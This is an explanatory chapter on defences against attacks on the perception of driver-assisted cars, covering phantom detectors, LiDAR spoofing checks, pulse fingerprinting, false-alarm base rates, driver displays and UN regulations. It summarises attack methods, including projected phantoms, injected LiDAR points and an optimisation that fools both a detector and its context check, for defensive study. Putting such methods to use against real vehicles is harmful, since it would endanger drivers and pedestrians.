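A car can compare its detections with evidence the attacker has not altered and raise an alert about a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. In their 2022 review, Shen and colleagues call this consistency checking. The software either compares a detection with an independent source, such as a map or a second sensor, or tests whether the data follow a rule that holds for real objects. The value of these alerts depends on how often they are right and how the car or its driver responds.

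### Maps and second sensors

If a map lists a stop sign that the camera has not detected, the car can brake anyway or alert the driver. Braking is the stronger defence, because an alert has to wait until the camera should have detected the sign. If the camera normally detects a stop sign from 80 m and the car is travelling at 72 km/h, as in the earlier example of a missed stop, hard braking has to begin 29 m before the stop line. An alert at 80 m therefore gives the driver 2.6 seconds to react, compared with 1.9 seconds for a driver who has to notice that the car is not slowing down.

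Maps help less against false signs. Roadworks bring real signs that no map contains, so a car cannot ignore every sign that is missing from its map. It could follow the map or the sign, whichever requires the lower speed. That rule would have kept McAfee's test cars at 35 mph, but it would also make a car stop for a false stop sign. Comparing signs with a map also fails if the car is wrong about its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that injects false LiDAR points to cause such errors, and recommends LiDARs with randomised pulses as one countermeasure.

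Comparing sensors involves a similar trade-off between missing pedestrians and braking for phantoms. In a made-up example, a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses 1 in 10,000. A car that brakes only when both do misses about 1 in 50, but it will not brake for a phantom that fools only the camera. The car could also slow down gently when the sensors disagree and gather more evidence, which limits the harm from a wrong decision.

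### A detector for phantoms

Nassi's team, whose projected pedestrian made a Tesla brake, also designed GhostBusters, a defence that needs only the camera. When the car's ordinary software detects a road sign, four small neural networks each analyse one aspect of the image, and a fifth combines their outputs to determine whether the sign is real.

| Network | Input | Evidence of a phantom |
|---|---|---|
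| Context | The surroundings, with the sign cut out | A place where signs do not normally stand |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel | More light than a real sign gives off |
| Depth | Apparent movement between frames | A flat scene with no foreground or background |

The depth network relies on nearby things shifting more than distant ones in the image as the car moves. A picture on a wall shifts with the wall, so the network should expose a projected pedestrian more easily than a projected sign, since real signs are also flat.

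The team filmed real signs on city streets at night and phantoms on nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms with no false alarms, while a single network trained for the whole task detected 97.6%. At least one of the four networks disagreed with the others on 90% of the images, which suggests that each contributed different information. When the team added GhostBusters to seven sign detectors, the success rate of phantom attacks fell from 81–99.7% to an average below 1%.

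The team set the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, so their absence is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, a test on *n* real signs with no false alarms would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/*n*. If half the test images showed real signs, that limit is about 1 in 850. The recordings were also made at night, so they don't show how the detector would perform in daylight.

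If the car ignores every sign that GhostBusters rejects, an attacker could try to make a real stop sign look like a phantom, perhaps by shining a bright light on it, so that the car ignores that sign too.

### Physical checks on LiDAR data

Jiachen Sun's team, which imitated distant cars with false LiDAR points, also proposed a way to detect the attack. Few laser pulses should pass through the space a real car occupies, but a cluster of false points leaves most of that space open. According to the team's project page, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, checking for open space cut the attack's success rate from about 80% to 5.5% without making the detector less accurate.

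*MirrorGuard* (2026) applies a related rule to mirrors, which make reflected objects appear behind them. The software looks for a flat board and calculates the share of a suspicious object's points that lie behind it along the same beam. Laser light cannot pass through a solid board, so a high share suggests a reflection. Before raising an alarm, the software also checks the object's height, the strength of its returns and whether it persists from scan to scan. Waiting for more scans should reduce false alarms, but at ten scans a second, five scans take half a second.

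Pulse fingerprinting, described earlier, can keep many false points out of the data. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes an early version that encodes information from a cryptographic circuit in the laser light. A simpler version checks for a random gap between paired pulses, such as 300 nanoseconds for one measurement and 480 for the next.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a flood of fake pulses can defeat this check because some pairs will have roughly the right gap by chance. If fake pulses arrive at random, every 200 nanoseconds on average, and the receiver tolerates an error of 20 nanoseconds either way, it will accept about one false pair on average in a 1,000-nanosecond measurement. The paper's new LiDAR chip also varies the relative strength of the two pulses, for example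 from 5:3 to 4:5. If one chance pair in ten has the right ratio, the receiver accepts a false pair in only about one measurement in ten.

Rejecting the false pairs does not recover a real return that the flood has masked. However, a sudden rise in rejected pulses would be good evidence of interference, and the car could respond by slowing down.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can design around a defence once they know how it works. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a randomised object detector, therefore follows Shannon's maxim, a rule from cryptography, and assumes that the attacker knows the whole system except for the random values it generates while running.

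Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *ADC* how much this knowledge can help. They attacked a defence that learns which objects usually appear together. For instance, if an attacker makes a stop sign at a junction look like a speed-limit sign, the defence can flag it as out of place. Against earlier attacks, the defence had an AUC-ROC above 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from normal data.

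Yin's team looked for changes to the image that would fool the object detector and the context check together. In simplified form, their search minimises

*L*(detector) + α*L*(context)

The first term is large when the detector does not give the attacker's chosen label, and the second is large when the context check rates the scene as abnormal. The parameter α sets the balance between them. In most settings, the altered images fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and passed the context check more than 80% of the time.

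These digital changes could affect the whole picture, including the objects around the sign. A physical attacker would find this much harder, because a sticker on a stop sign cannot alter the junction behind it. Even so, a defence's high score against old attacks is poor evidence of how well it will work against new ones.

Nassi's team attacked GhostBusters with eight white-box methods and found that the combined detector was, on average, more than 50% more accurate than its individual networks. An attacker with a projector also has little influence over some of the evidence, because the projector can change the colours on a wall but cannot give it the depth of a real scene.

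*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares each video frame with earlier ones, because an object that was there a moment ago should not suddenly disappear. This persistence check should help if a patch begins to hide a sign partway through the car's approach, but not if the patch hides the sign from the start, because the earlier frames then contain no sign to compare.

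A defence can also cause errors. Chen and colleagues filtered images before passing them to OpenPilot's network, to try to disrupt any attack pattern. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise, using random settings. The table shows the average error in the estimated distance to the car ahead, in metres. Negative values mean the car seemed closer than it was.

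| Filter | Random noise, 0–20 m | Random noise, 60–80 m | Strongest attack, 0–20 m | Strongest attack, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.1 | 34.5 | 8.5 |
| Median blurring | 0.0 | −1.9 | 25.6 | 2.2 |
| Randomisation | 4.5 | −24.2 | 5.0 | −21.3 |

Randomisation removed most of the attack's effect at close range. But it also made distant cars seem more than 20 m too close, even when the image contained only random noise. A car with this filter might brake needlessly in ordinary traffic, even though it will probably never be attacked.

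### Why most alarms would be false

If attacks are much rarer than a detector's mistakes, most of its alarms will be false even when it makes few mistakes. Let *p* be the share of signs under attack, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* the share of normal signs that set it off. The share of alarms that are real is then

*dp*/(*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the earlier example, a fleet of a million cars reads 20 million signs a day. If an attacker alters one sign that 100 of those cars pass each day, a detector that catches 99.4% of attacks, as GhostBusters did in its test, would raise about 99 real alarms a day.

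| False alarms per normal sign | False alarms per driver per year | False alarms in the fleet per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.07 | 200 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 20 | 83% |

At one false alarm per 10,000 signs, 95% of alarms are false if an attack is under way every day. If the attack lasted only one day a year, about 1 alarm in 7,300 would be real. These rates are per sign, but software that checks every frame has many more chances to make a mistake. If a sign stays in view for 40 frames and the detector errs independently in 1 frame in 10,000, it raises a false alarm at about 1 sign in 250, or 29 times a year for each driver.

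AUC-ROC does not reflect this problem, because it ignores how rare attacks are. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) shows this for attacks that send false messages over a car's internal network. It also uses AUC-PR, a score that reflects what share of alarms are real. Two of the attacks differed by only 0.168 in AUC-ROC but by 0.777 in AUC-PR. Even the rarest attack in the test affected 5.4% of the data, far more than anyone would expect for altered road signs.

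If 1 alarm in 20 is real, a driver should still look up at every alarm, because a glance takes almost no effort. As with the checks discussed earlier, a response is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in a real attack is more than about 20 times the harm or inconvenience it causes. Braking hard with a car close behind may not be worthwhile. But drivers do not know these odds. They learn from their own experience, in which nearly every alarm has been false, and people tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to alarms that are usually false. If the alarm sounds only once in 16 months, a driver may not remember what it means.

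The manufacturer can make better use of the same alarms by grouping them by location. At one false alarm per 10,000 signs, a normal sign that 100 cars pass each day would set off an alarm about once every 100 days, while the attacked sign would set off 99 in a day. Faded or oddly placed signs would also cause repeated alarms, but someone could inspect them. Grouping alarms comes too late to help the first cars that pass an attacked sign, and it does not help against an image that appears on a billboard for half a second in front of one car.

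### Displays and explanations

A display that shows what the car has detected can help without an alarm if the driver notices what is missing. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. The preprint and conference paper describe the same experiment. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car did not ask them to take over. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car.

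A quarter of the drivers had no display. The others saw coloured boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, or both, overlaid on their view of the road. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran into the hazard.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the results. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. However, drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situational awareness 0.61 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than drivers with no display. Drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over, and the researchers conclude that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness.

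That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over, and success may have raised their ratings. The study found no direct effect of the displays, but it could have missed one. Only 12 drivers used each type of display, and the team calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Drivers who took over did not necessarily avoid a crash. The simulator counted any clear steering or braking before the collision as a success and skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before impact. If the car was travelling at 30 mph, it would cover about 15 m in that time, roughly the distance it needs to stop under hard braking, so many of the later responses would probably have come too late. Drivers were also less successful at night and acted about 0.6 seconds later.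 The paper's tables show lower awareness at night, although its discussion describes awareness as higher.

Showing drivers the planned path raised their trust by 16 points on its own and by 21 points with the boxes. The average trust rating across all drivers was 46. More trust is not obviously a benefit here, because it rose while the car was failing repeatedly. Adding the path to the boxes lowered drivers' awareness, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

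None of the failures was caused by an attack. A missing box could help a driver notice that the car had failed to detect a pedestrian, but a phantom would get a box, which might make it more convincing.

Explanations may help drivers take over more smoothly, but not faster. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) tested 64 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car, comparing a basic interface with one that gave explanations. The explanations did not significantly shorten takeover times for planned (*p* = 0.295) or unplanned (*p* = 0.340) takeovers. They did reduce the variation in steering angle by 58% and in sideways speed by 46%, and greatly increased trust. This study did not involve attacks either, and smoother steering helps little if the driver takes over too late.

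Li and colleagues at Penn State included attacks in their Level 3 simulator. They varied the type of attack, the car's reliability and whether it offered explanations. Their preliminary results from 2025 suggest that the benefit of explanations depended on the type of attack, but their abstract gives no figures. That would make sense, because a car can only explain what its software has registered. It can report that two sensors disagree, but it can't report an object that a fully successful hiding attack has kept it from detecting.

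### What driver monitoring can detect

Driver monitoring systems use a camera to estimate where the driver is looking, sensors in the steering wheel to detect hands, or both. They can warn a driver who has looked away for several seconds, which helps with errors that an attentive person would easily correct. Their rules have to be strict, though, because in the San Antonio crash a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the car's timer.

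A gaze camera cannot detect whether the driver has understood what is on the road. A system that checks only gaze would probably not have warned the drivers in Aliebrahimi's simulator who noticed the stickers but still let the car run the stop sign. In the 48-driver study, drivers with higher awareness ratings had a slightly longer delay between a brain response linked to attention and the first muscle activity. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not always act as soon as they notice a problem.

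A more advanced system could compare the driver's gaze with the objects the car has detected and warn a driver who has not looked at a pedestrian ahead. It could not warn the driver about a stop sign that an attack has hidden from the car, because the sign would not be among the detected objects.

### What the UN regulations require

Two regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) address parts of this problem, and one of them, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers cybersecurity. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne, manufacturers need a certified system for managing cyber risks and must prove that each vehicle type has protection against them before it goes on sale. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. A guide from the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) sets out separate procedures for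 auditing the manufacturer's management system and for assessing and testing the vehicle.

VicOne's *What is UN R155?* lists attacks on a vehicle's sensors among the threats manufacturers must consider. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), regulators have also adopted an amendment with better explanations and examples of spoofing. False LiDAR returns seem to fit this description. It is less clear whether a sticker on a public road sign does, because the attacker never touches the car or its software.

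UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force in September of that year and covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. UNECE states in the introduction that drivers always remain responsible and must permanently monitor their surroundings and the system's performance. The regulation also has rules for detecting disengaged drivers, validating the system and monitoring its operation.

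Regulators are considering stricter rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal that would strengthen monitoring of disengaged drivers, set controllability requirements for complex situations, and require validation that includes physical tests and data from cars in service. Another 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify how a car assesses whether its driver is watching the road.

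Regulation 155 covers the manufacturer's processes and the vehicle's protection. Regulation 171 covers the assistance system and makes the driver responsible for monitoring it. Neither appears to require a test of whether drivers notice and correct the car's mistakes when its perception has been manipulated, so a car could meet both regulations without anyone having tested whether its driver would notice in time to brake that the car had missed a stop sign.
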